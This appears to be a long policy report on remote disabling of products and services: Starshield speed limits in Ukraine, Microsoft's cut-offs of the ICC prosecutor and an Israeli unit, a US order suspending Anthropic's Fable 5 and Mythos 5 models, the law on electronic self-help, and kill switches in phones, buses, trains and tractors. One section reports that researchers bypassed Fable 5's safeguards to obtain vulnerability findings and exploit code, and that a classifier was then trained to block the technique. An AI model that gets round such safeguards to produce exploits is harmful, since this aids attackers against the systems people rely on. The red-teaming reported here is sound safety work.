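| 21st | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Nobody in the administration ordered it, but Musk may have been involved |
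| 22nd | Vice President Vance | Musk would understandably not want to act without government direction |
| 24th | Musk | SpaceX had restricted civilian Starlink, and the government controlled any change to Starshield |

Reuters's version, carried by The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), is the most specific, but all three of its sources are anonymous. A senior official told Reuters that Trump "never made such a request". h.ua's summary of the Reuters report, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), notes that this denial did not cover other people in the White House. A possible motive is that Washington was reportedly pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Zelensky said the restriction reflected political will, not a technical problem. A technical fault would also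 be unlikely to impose a limit of exactly 100 mph.

Musk's account changed. He first suggested that questions about Starshield should go to the Pentagon. This was consistent with his March statement, quoted in TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence*, that the US government operates Starshield and SpaceX does not control it. On 24 October he wrote that Ukraine had broken civilian Starlink's terms by using it for "offensive drone strikes to kill people", and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply enforced our terms." But he still maintained that the government controlled whatever had happened to Starshield, according to the Associated Press story in Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*.

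Both parts of Musk's account could be true if each service had its own restriction. Beskrestnov disputed the first part, saying that long-standing limits on civilian Starlink in Ukraine already made such strikes impossible. Trump's account is hard to reconcile with the second part. Asked on 22 October whether he had requested that the limit be lifted, Trump avoided the question and said of Musk that "he put it back". The Wall Street Journal had also reported that Musk agreed to lift the restrictions. If so, SpaceX was at least able to change Starshield's settings, whoever had the authority to order a change.

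At first it was unclear whether the restriction had ended. On the day Trump announced that the service was back at full speed, a senior European official said that nothing had changed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026). Full speed returned on 24 October, ten days after the restriction began. The limit was back by 12 November, according to Zoria's *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026) and SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). Three days later, Zelensky warned that restrictions threatened the defence of Ukraine's energy system before winter.

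Ukraine protested much more openly than in 2022. Zelensky publicly told Musk that the slowdown was a "big mistake". In the US Senate, the Republican Thom Tillis announced an investigation into the Pentagon's role, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal opened his own inquiry. The episode also worried customers with no connection to Ukraine. Within days, the software company Palantir promised that it could not shut off NATO's AI system, according to Euronews' *Palantir says NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’* (2026).

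### Microsoft, the court and the Israeli unit

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies risked penalties if they provided services to him. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

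Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as a whole. This is consistent with the report that Khan lost his email, but its wording leaves unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so after discussing the sanctions with Microsoft.

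Either way, the court concluded that it was too dependent. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Zendis, a company owned by the German state. The loss of one mailbox contributed to this decision, and the court had good reason to expect more trouble because the United States was also sanctioning its judges.

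In the second case, Microsoft acted against a customer that the American government supported. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft commissioned an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said that mass surveillance of civilians broke Microsoft's terms of service.

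Smith also said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's stored data. A cloud company can therefore identify and disable a particular customer's services without reading that customer's data. It can also leave other services running, as Microsoft did with its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Microsoft cut off the service about seven weeks after the press report. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of publication and was planning to use Amazon's cloud. If that is right, the cut-off probably did little to stop the surveillance. A vendor can cut off a service instantly, but publicity or a long review beforehand gives a customer time to leave, and a customer with valuable data has good reason to do so.

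### The AI models that disappeared for 19 days

The closest precedent for remotely disabling AI models came in June 2026. On the 9th, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It had also given a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday the 12th, the company received a government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

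Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Fortune (2026) reported the shutoff shortly after midnight, so the models were shut off within about seven hours of the letter's arrival. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

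Anthropic cut off Americans too, although the order did not require it, because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained. It could tell which model a customer was requesting, so it could withdraw two models and leave the rest running.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to find some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If those results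 are right, attackers could still get from other models almost everything that withdrawing Fable 5 denied them.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, and the Commerce Department did not present its own evidence in the letter. However, researchers at the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the later safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government could still reasonably have worried that someone would extend a narrow bypass into a more dangerous one. In that case, stopping access during an investigation would have been a precaution, but limiting the order to foreign nationals was odd because an American criminal could use the same bypass.

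The government began to ease the restrictions on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls after a review. Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day, 19 days after the order. It said it would re-enable the models on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible, so the shutoff had reached those services too. Anthropic does not explain whether it disabled the models there itself or asked the partners to do so.

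Access came back on somewhat different terms. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, to give governments an agreed basis for deciding when to act.

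Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", a figure that presumably counts everyone who could have used it. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. The organisations with Mythos 5 had a more practical complaint, that an order meant to protect computer systems took away a tool they were using to defend them. Even the American organisations had to wait two weeks to get it back.

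The shutoff worked technically, and Anthropic did not have to do anything on customers' machines. The case is weaker evidence of the harm such a shutoff can do. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. An order covering all of Anthropic's models, or a model that a hospital or bank had used for a year, would have been much more disruptive.

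European governments paid more attention to what could happen than to the actual damage. Reiners of the Center for European Policy Analysis thinks they overreacted. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026), he describes the order as a "kneejerk response" to the alleged jailbreak that used the only tool the administration had. He argues that a government trying to coerce its allies could do so in ways that would hurt its own most profitable companies less.

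He is probably right about the motive, since the order also affected American customers and ended without any reported concession from Europe. But a European company that loses a model to a hasty decision is no better off than one that loses it to a deliberate threat, and may find the cut-off harder to predict. The US government has done little to reassure such customers. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign a supply-chain agreement and first asked for guaranteed access to American chips and AI models, but did not get even an informal promise. Reiners recommends that the United States give one, partly because Chinese models with downloadable weights are now cheap and good enough to attract European buyers.

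### Why cut-offs hit the wrong people

A supplier can filter users only by what its systems record, such as an account, a location, a speed or a model name. The reason for a cut-off usually depends on something they don't record, such as a user's nationality or a drone's purpose. The supplier therefore has to filter by the closest substitute in its records, and everyone who matches it loses service, even if the reason doesn't apply to them.

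| Cut-off | Intended target | What the supplier filtered by | Who else it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, January 2026 | Russian strike drones | Speed | Other fast-moving users |
| Starlink registration | Terminals in Russian hands | Registration | Owners who had not registered |
| Starshield, October 2026 | Disputed | Speed | Drones defending Ukrainian cities |
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit | A surveillance project | Particular services on one customer's account | Nobody, as far as is known |
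| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals | Model | American customers |

Microsoft's cut-off of the Israeli unit was the most precise and the slowest. The company spent weeks establishing which services the unit was using and for what, whereas Anthropic had only hours. A supplier under an order that takes effect immediately will tend to cut off too many customers, because it can apologise afterwards to those it cut off by mistake but may face penalties for failing to cut off one the order covers.

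Better records would reduce these mistakes. If AI developers verified their customers' nationality, a similar order would leave Americans connected. Foreign customers might not welcome that change, because part of the pressure to lift the June order presumably came from American companies that had also lost access. A government would find it easier to issue and maintain an order that spared those companies. Ukraine's registration list has the same drawback. It protects Ukrainian terminals from a crude rule, but it would also make it simple to disconnect only Ukrainian ones.

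### Who decides, and how a customer would know

The Commerce Department was clearly responsible for the June shutoff, because Anthropic disclosed the order within hours. Responsibility in the other cases ranges from fairly clear to unknown. Microsoft said the decision about the Israeli unit was its own. Musk reportedly decided alone in 2022, although he had spent weeks discussing the war with senior American officials. In the cases of the court's email and the October speed limit, the government could direct or pressure the company involved, and the public statements left out who had made the change.

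This uncertainty is a practical problem because a customer who does not know who made a decision does not know whom to ask to reverse it. Ukraine had faced this problem before October. Zelensky said in August that his defence ministry had told him Musk had approved the use of Starlink over Russian territory, so he needed only Trump's approval. According to the Kyiv Independent, he blamed the resulting misunderstanding for the failure to secure that access and for damaging relations with the White House.

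When a supplier cuts off a service, responsibility is hard to establish. The owner of the disabled robot vacuum cleaner could examine it and find that a kill command had been issued, but a customer whose service stops has no such evidence, because the change was made on the supplier's computers. In 2022, Ukrainian soldiers could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision by the supplier. In July 2025, a software fault took Starlink down around the world for several hours, and it looked to a Ukrainian commander like an outage "across the entire front".

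SpaceX's internal records should show who changed the Starshield limit and when, and the Pentagon's should show whether anyone asked for the change. Customers cannot demand to see either set of records. Congressional investigators may be able to, but an order given by telephone might leave little record.

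## What the law allows a supplier to switch off

When a supplier disables software to enforce a contract without first going to court, American lawyers call it electronic self-help. The idea comes from repossession. If a customer stops paying for a car, the lender can usually take it back without asking a judge, as long as nobody breaches the peace, which in practice rules out violence, threats and forced entry. Courts have tolerated some trickery. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) cites a nineteenth-century case in which creditors repossessed a piano by posing as piano tuners.

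These rules are part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of commercial law that American states have largely adopted. The code also lets a lender disable equipment where it stands if it is too heavy to take away. Courts around 1990 tended to treat software as goods, so a software company could argue that the same rule covered programs. Gitter thinks the rule fits software badly. The ban on breaching the peace exists to prevent fights, but a supplier who disables a program over a telephone line never meets the customer. The code also gives a debtor in default no compensation for lost business. That matters little when the creditor takes a piano, but a company can lose far more when a program is shut down than it paid for the program.

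### Logisticon's call to Revlon

Electronic self-help became notorious through a dispute over warehouse inventory software. Logisticon, a California firm with annual sales of under $20 million, had written the software for Revlon, a cosmetics company with sales of $3 billion. Revlon said it had never worked properly. According to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990), Revlon told Logisticon on 9 October 1990 that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments until Logisticon fixed the bugs.

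In the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. Logisticon already had access because its programmers had needed it to develop and test their work. A few hours later Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, told Revlon by fax that he had been "forced into using the only leverage available". He offered to restore the software once the two companies agreed on payment.

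Revlon's distribution centres in Phoenix and in Edison, New Jersey, stopped for three days, and the company sent hundreds of workers home. Gitter puts the delayed deliveries at $20 million. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* reports Revlon's claim that the shutdown kept it from shipping up to $60 million in goods. The article gives the disputed bill as $180,000, so even on the lower figure Logisticon held up goods worth more than 100 times the bill. Revlon had two other distribution centres and expected no shortages in shops, so many of these sales were probably delayed rather than lost.

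Logisticon restored the software on 19 October. Revlon sued three days later, accusing it of extortion. The companies settled out of court on undisclosed terms, so no judge decided whether Logisticon had acted lawfully or which company was right about the software. The shutdown showed that Revlon was getting real use from a product it refused to pay for in full, but the product could still have been defective.

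### What the courts accepted and what they punished

A federal court in Minnesota ruled on a remote shutdown the following year, in *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.* Quimbee's summary of the case gives the following facts. Farrell sold farm equipment and ran its business on software from a company called ADP. Under the software licence, a customer who defaulted could lose the licence. In June 1987, with Farrell's account well overdue, ADP gave notice that it would end its services on 8 July unless Farrell paid. ADP deactivated the software that day and switched it back on after Farrell paid. According to ADP, Farrell then unplugged its modem so that ADP could not regain access, and stopped paying.

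The affiliated company that had leased Farrell its hardware sued for unpaid rent. Farrell and a second dealer countersued over the deactivations under a federal racketeering law, arguing that ADP had no authority to enter their systems for that purpose. According to Gitter, the court found that the contract authorised ADP's access because the customers' default had triggered the cancellation clause. The second dealer's complaint was especially weak because that dealer had asked ADP to deactivate its software when it changed to another system.

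Other courts ruled against suppliers that used disabling code. In *Frank & Sons v. Information Solutions*, a 1988 Oklahoma case, the supplier had put a "drop-dead" device in its software without telling the customer, and the court barred the supplier from using it. In *Clayton X-Ray Co. v. Professional Systems Corp.*, a 1991 Missouri appeals case, a programmer had used a locking device to enforce a contract with a client, and the court imposed punitive damages.

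The Oklahoma customer had not agreed to a shutdown and had no chance to prepare. Farrell knew that it could lose the licence, had weeks of warning and could end the shutdown by paying. Revlon's case would have fallen between these two, because Revlon knew it was withholding money but disputed the debt and got no warning. Because there were so few decisions, and none from a high court, a supplier in Logisticon's position could not have known whether it would win.

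### Section 816 and the fight over a uniform law

The most serious attempt to settle the matter was the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The states appoint the conference's members, who are lawyers, judges and law professors, to draft such laws, which take effect only in states whose legislatures pass them.

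Section 816 of UCITA let a supplier use electronic self-help after cancelling a licence for breach, but only if the customer had separately agreed to a term allowing it. Clicking "OK" on the whole licence was not enough. The supplier then had to give a person named by the customer 15 days' notice, describing the alleged breach and saying whom to contact about it. It could not shut the software down if it had reason to know that doing so would cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest affecting third parties. The customer could ask a court to stop the shutdown, and could claim damages for a wrongful one.

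Business customers thought this gave suppliers too much power. McDonald (2000), a lawyer at the Principal Financial Group, set out their objections in *Protecting Your Corporate Client Against the Pitfalls of UCITA*, a paper for other corporate lawyers. She rejected the comparison with a car loan because a missed instalment is easy to establish, while software disputes are usually about whether the program works or who may use it. A customer that could not run its business without the program might pay money it did not owe to avoid a shutdown, so the threat alone gave the supplier an advantage.

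She also doubted the safeguards. Notice by email counted even if the recipient was on holiday and never read it, and 15 days might be too short to prepare a case and get a hearing. A small supplier might have no money to pay a customer with a good claim for damages. She feared that disabling code was a security hole, which the intrusion at Texas Auto Center later confirmed.

The drafters replied that section 816 restricted a power suppliers already had. Their position appears in a November 2001 meeting agenda posted online by the law firm Steptoe. The existing rules for secured loans and leases let a supplier disable goods without prior notice. Deleting section 816, as one proposal suggested, would leave customers under those rules. A complete ban might hurt small software companies, which could not easily afford to sue.

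Both sides had a point, because one was comparing section 816 with the written law and the other with what suppliers did in practice. The section gave customers more protection than the text of the Uniform Commercial Code did. But McDonald believed suppliers rarely used self-help because the law was unclear and they feared liability. Clear instructions for doing it safely could have made shutdowns more common, even though each one had to meet stricter conditions.

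In the summer of 2000 the drafters conceded a ban on electronic self-help in mass-market transactions. This protected consumers but, in McDonald's reading, almost no medium or large businesses. In 2002 they banned self-help altogether and, in their announcement *Amendments to UCITA approved*, promised suppliers a faster remedy in court instead. According to InternetNews' *Free Speech for Software Critics?*, the head of AFFECT, a coalition opposing the act, objected that companies would still be able to disable a customer's software over what they saw as misuse.

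That complaint probably concerned another section of the act, 605, which allowed "automatic restraints" such as a limit on how many people could use a program at once. McDonald had noticed that the definition did not require a restraint to be automatic, so a supplier in a dispute with a customer over licence terms might disable the software under section 605 and avoid the conditions in section 816. Virginia's version closes much of this gap. A supplier there cannot use an automatic restraint to enforce remedies for a breach of contract, according to LegalFix's *Electronic regulation of performance*. A limit that operates automatically, whether or not there has been a breach, does not count as self-help.

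Under that rule, a licence that expires on a fixed date is much easier to defend than a command sent during a dispute, even though both stop the program, because the customer can see the expiry date coming and the supplier cannot time it to win the dispute. But a supplier that renews a licence every month has a similar chance each month to stop the program during a dispute, by not renewing.

UCITA was already failing by the time of the 2002 ban. Only Virginia and Maryland had passed it, both in 2000. Iowa, West Virginia, North Carolina and Vermont passed laws to shield their residents from it, because suppliers could otherwise write contracts under Virginia or Maryland law and apply them to customers in other states. The American Library Association reported in August 2003 that the drafters had stopped spending money on promoting the act (*ALA News Re. NCCUSL ANNOUNCES DECISION ON UCITA AND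 PRESS RELEASE*). Self-help was only one reason it failed. Kaner, in *The UCITA Amendments*, attributes the strength of the opposition to the combined effect of the act's provisions, including those that let suppliers withhold licence terms until customers had paid and leave defects undisclosed.

Virginia never adopted the full ban. The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, as it stood in August 2026, still permits a supplier to disable a business customer's software if the customer has separately agreed to it. It requires 45 days' notice, three times as long as the original model required, and keeps the bans on mass-market use and on endangering the public. If these rules had applied to Logisticon, it would have had to wait until late November 1990 even if it had given notice on the day Revlon stopped paying, which would have given the two companies time to go to court.

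### California's compulsory switch

California took the opposite approach to phones and required manufacturers to provide a switch. The law was signed in August 2014 and covers smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state. Each phone must come with a way to stop a thief from using its main functions, including calls, texts and internet access, although emergency calls must still work. The lock must survive a reset, and the owner must be able to reverse it after getting the phone back. A seller who knowingly breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

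The owner controls whether this switch is enabled. The phone must offer to turn the lock on during setup, but the owner may decline or turn it off at any time. The manufacturer or the maker of the operating system still builds and runs the system that carries the command. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade group, had objected that hackers might use such a system to disable other people's phones. A government agency that wants to use it to interrupt communications must follow a separate statute, which generally requires a court order.

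The California law can't have caused most of the early decline in phone thefts, which began before it took effect. Consumer Reports estimated that thefts across the United States fell from 3.1 million phones in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. Apple had introduced its own kill switch, Activation Lock, in September 2013. Prosecutors campaigning for compulsory switches compared the six months before and after that date. In San Francisco, robberies of iPhones fell by 38%, while robberies of Samsung phones rose by 12%. In London, thefts of Apple devices fell by 24%, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 3%.

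The difference between the brands is the best evidence that locks deter thieves, because a general fall in street crime or better policing should have reduced thefts of both. But some thieves may have switched from iPhones to Samsung phones, in which case the lock displaced some thefts instead of preventing them. Samsung phones may also have become more common. The campaigners had an interest in the result, and six months is a short period.

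Any effect of phone locks on theft also depends on thieves being unable to sell a locked phone. London's phone thefts rose again in the 2020s, when nearly all new smartphones had locks. In 2025 the city's police said they had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China. Buyers abroad can use a locked phone for parts, or try to trick its owner into unlocking it.

### Whose interest the shutdown serves

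Courts and legislatures have been most suspicious of shutdowns that serve the supplier. The contract was enough in Farrell's case, but in October 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a clause in consumer leases for electric car batteries that let the lessor block recharging after it had terminated the contract. The court held that the clause put customers at an unfair disadvantage. A customer who disputed the termination would have to sue to get the battery working again, although ordinarily the party that wants its property back has to sue. Meanwhile, the customer would lose the use of the whole car, which the lessor did not own. The ruling addressed both problems Gitter saw in the Revlon affair, the supplier's power to act first and the damage to things it had never supplied.

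A more recent California law relies on disclosure. Since 1 January 2025, a seller of e-books, films, games or other digital goods may not advertise them with words like "buy" unless it makes clear that the customer is getting a licence. The rule does not apply to permanent downloads that the seller cannot take back. Such a notice would have helped the Kindle owners who thought they had bought *1984* understand that they held only a licence, but a seller that gives the notice can still revoke the licence.

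A shutdown for the owner's benefit raises fewer objections, and California was willing to require the shutdown feature because each owner could refuse to use it. That right separates this case from a shutdown for the supplier's benefit. Starter-interrupt devices also deter theft, but a borrower can't turn one off, and the lender can use it against them.

Public safety is the hardest purpose to fit into these rules, because the person who loses the product may be neither at fault nor in danger. In a case like the Note 7, giving owners a right to refuse would defeat the purpose. The bills on AI shutdown also concern public safety. But safety can also be a reason to leave a product on. Section 816 barred suppliers from shutting down software when outsiders would suffer serious harm, and Verizon had a similar reason for delaying Samsung's update. The Kindle settlement's exceptions for malware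 and court orders include no rule for weighing such risks against each other.

A supplier can often use the same switch for all three purposes. Because the legal safeguards depend on why it acted, a supplier in a commercial dispute has a reason to call the shutdown a safety measure. A court can test that claim only if the customer can sue, and a business that has lost essential software may have to settle first, as Revlon's three idle days suggest.

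## How customers protect themselves against remote disabling

Customers need to prepare their defences before they lose essential software, because afterwards they are in a poor position to sue. They have disconnected products from their makers, examined and altered the software, campaigned for new rules and bought from other suppliers. Vendors have responded with promises, some of which are easier for customers to check than others.

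### Disconnecting: buses in a Norwegian mine

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, which organises public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested two electric buses in a mine at Sandvika, outside Oslo, where the rock shielded them from outside signals. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer partly owned by the Chinese state. The other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Bus-News reports that the test was called "Lion Cage".

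Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, while the Dutch bus could not. The manufacturer had direct digital access to each Yutong bus of this kind for updates and diagnosis. It could also use a Romanian SIM card to reach the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop a bus or make it unusable, but did not report that anyone had done so, even as a test. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

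Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the bus's communication unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

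These accounts are partly compatible. Ruter agrees that nobody can drive the buses remotely. Yutong's list of protected systems leaves out the battery, and cutting the power would stop a bus even without access to its brakes. But Yutong's claim that updates do not affect the control systems is hard to reconcile with the access Ruter found. The Danish transport company Movia said that, according to the Norwegian advisers, the problem affects every vehicle with this kind of electronics, wherever it was built (Fortune, *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback*, 2025).

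Ruter announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and began developing firewalls to keep control of the buses local. It also planned to delay incoming signals so its staff could examine updates before they reached a bus. Ruter expected this to be easy because the bus's critical functions had only one connection to the outside world.

Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), one of whom is a researcher on the test project, later disputed claims in the Norwegian press that an operator could prevent remote disabling just by taking out the SIM card. Their article in *ITS Norway mener* said nobody had demonstrated this in the mine, where the testers had only suggested isolating the communication module. Signals can also reach a modern bus by wifi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a manufacturer could hide an electronic SIM inside a chip. The project planned to test SIM removal in autumn 2026,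 but Breivik and Tjomsland already expected it to be insufficient.

They add that the manufacturer encrypts its updates, which casts doubt on Ruter's plan to inspect them. Staff who can't read an update can still hold it back or test it on one bus first. A test would catch an update that stops the bus immediately, but could miss one designed to act months later.

Disconnecting a bus also has drawbacks. Operators use its data to find faults before it breaks down, and remote updates correct errors without a visit to the workshop. England's 600 or so Yutong buses do without remote updates. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises a letter to a parliamentary committee, which states that garages install the software on these buses. The operator therefore decides when a bus gets new software, although Yutong still supplies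 it. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reports that a British investigation concluded in January 2026 that remote disabling was technically possible. Britain kept buying the buses because there was no evidence of sabotage.

### Examining and altering the software

A firewall would probably not have helped the Polish railways whose trains stopped after servicing, because the locks researchers found in those trains worked without any outside command.

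The trains were from the Impuls series made by the Polish company Newag, and several railways used them. For years they had become inoperable, often after maintenance at workshops that competed with Newag. One of these workshops, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), hired specialists from a hacker group called Dragon Sector to find out why. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, describes what they found in the trains' control software:

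- Some trains locked when their GPS position was inside an area that covered an independent workshop.
- Standing still for more than 21 days was another condition for a lock.
- One train stopped working every year from 21 November to 1 December and from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

The trade site RAILTARGET mentions another function meant to stop a train after a million kilometres. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy, and other railways reported similar experiences.

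Newag denies installing any locks. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. In its later lawsuit against SPS and the researchers, however, Newag states that the defendants installed no modified software on the trains. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since someone must have installed the locks. Woźniak, who openly sides with the researchers, emphasizes the change.

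To study the software, the researchers had to decompile it, which means turning machine code back into a form people can read. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag now argues that the ruling does not protect the researchers, because they corrected no error and got the trains running without changing the program. Woźniak replies that nobody can know which small adjustment a machine needs without first understanding how it works.

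Newag (2025) argues in a white paper that unauthorised interference endangers passengers and that the researchers' public talks teach people to attack controllers other manufacturers also use. This does not explain why the trains stopped in the first place, but safety is a reasonable concern with a train, and the researchers took some account of it. They did not alter the control program, because a new version would have needed certification before the trains could legally run. As a result, they left the November and December lock in place on the train that had it.

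The first hearing took place in Warsaw on 28 August 2024. Newag sought almost six million zloty (about €1.4 million) for copyright infringement and damage to its reputation. The judge refused its request to close the trial to the public. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains. RAILTARGET says the companies have now sued each other. There seems to be no verdict yet.

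The examination helped the railways get trains back and learn why they had stopped, but the examiners have had to defend themselves in court. Newag's sales seem to have suffered little. Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026) reports that a Polish region ordered seven more Impuls trains in January 2026, under an agreement it had made with Newag less than a year after the findings became public.

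American farmers have altered software for similar reasons. After a repair, a Deere machine may run only in a reduced "limp mode" until somebody enters the manufacturer's code. One farmer estimated that a single wait for a dealer to enter it cost between $30,000 and $60,000. Some farmers have used unofficial copies of the dealers' software. An article in The Conversation described the hacked Deere display shown at DEF CON in 2022 as a way for farmers to repair or retune their machines without the company. The article, by researchers who study repair, also found that most people cannot repair their own devices, partly because manufacturers have kept the tools from them for so long.

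Farmers have a stronger legal position than the Polish researchers. American copyright law generally prohibits breaking digital locks, but the US Copyright Office has made an exception for tractor repair, which it has to renew every three years. The exception allows farmers to get past a lock but does not oblige Deere to provide the manuals, codes and diagnostic software that would make this unnecessary. Farmers have campaigned for laws that would require Deere to provide them.

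### Changing the rules: farmers and John Deere

In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation. Deere promised farmers and independent repairers access, on "fair and reasonable" terms, to manuals, diagnostic software and the codes needed to activate parts. In return, the Farm Bureau promised to encourage its state organisations not to support repair laws that went further than the memorandum.

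The Farm Bureau had given up a good deal for a promise it could not enforce. The memorandum set no penalty if Deere broke it, and Deere could withdraw with 30 days' notice. The text was also unclear about which software farmers would get, though this was the most important tool. One clause promised them the same software that dealers had, but others referred to Customer Service ADVISOR, a more limited version that farmers had already found inadequate.

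iFixit compares the memorandum with an earlier agreement on cars. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2012 that gave independent garages access to diagnostic data, and carmakers then agreed to apply it across the country. They later moved repair functions to wireless telematics, which the law did not cover. Massachusetts campaigners needed a second vote in 2020 to close the gap, and won it with 75% of the vote. The same could happen with any rule about remote disabling that names a particular channel, because the manufacturer can usually build another.

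The campaign against Deere continued after the memorandum. Colorado passed a repair law for farm equipment that April. In January 2025, Illinois, Minnesota and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, sued Deere. They accused the company of monopolising repairs by giving the fully functional diagnostic software only to its dealers, two years after it had promised to share its tools. Deere denied breaking the law. In June 2025 a federal judge rejected its attempt to end the case early.

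Legal change is slow and needs many allies, but one success can help every owner, including those who could never hire a team of hackers. However, the FTC suit and the repair laws are about access to tools and information, so they mainly address withheld support. Even if a farmer had every tool a dealer has, Deere could still reach the tractor over its data link.

### Buying from someone else

Few customers can negotiate the independence that Israel obtained for its F-35s. Those that can't may choose a supplier they trust more, but Ruter's purchases show how hard this is. In August 2026, nearly a year after Ruter published its test, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reported that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses came from China and that Oslo had ordered 76 more.

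The Norwegian government proposed that month to give public buyers guidance on security and to let them ignore the requirement to buy zero-emission buses where security made this necessary, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). The transport minister said that Norway needs its buses for civil and military purposes in a crisis and should not depend too heavily on one supplier or country. The ministry invited comments until 19 November.

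The proposed exemption would give up some climate benefit, perhaps without improving security much, since diesel buses also run on software, as Breivik and Tjomsland point out. It makes more sense as a way to widen the choice of suppliers. Viseth (2026), in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*, reports that Ruter has postponed its zero-emission target by three years because of poor roads. The delay could also allow Ruter to choose more European buses. Ruter's communications director said that Europe's vehicle industry had not kept pace with China's.

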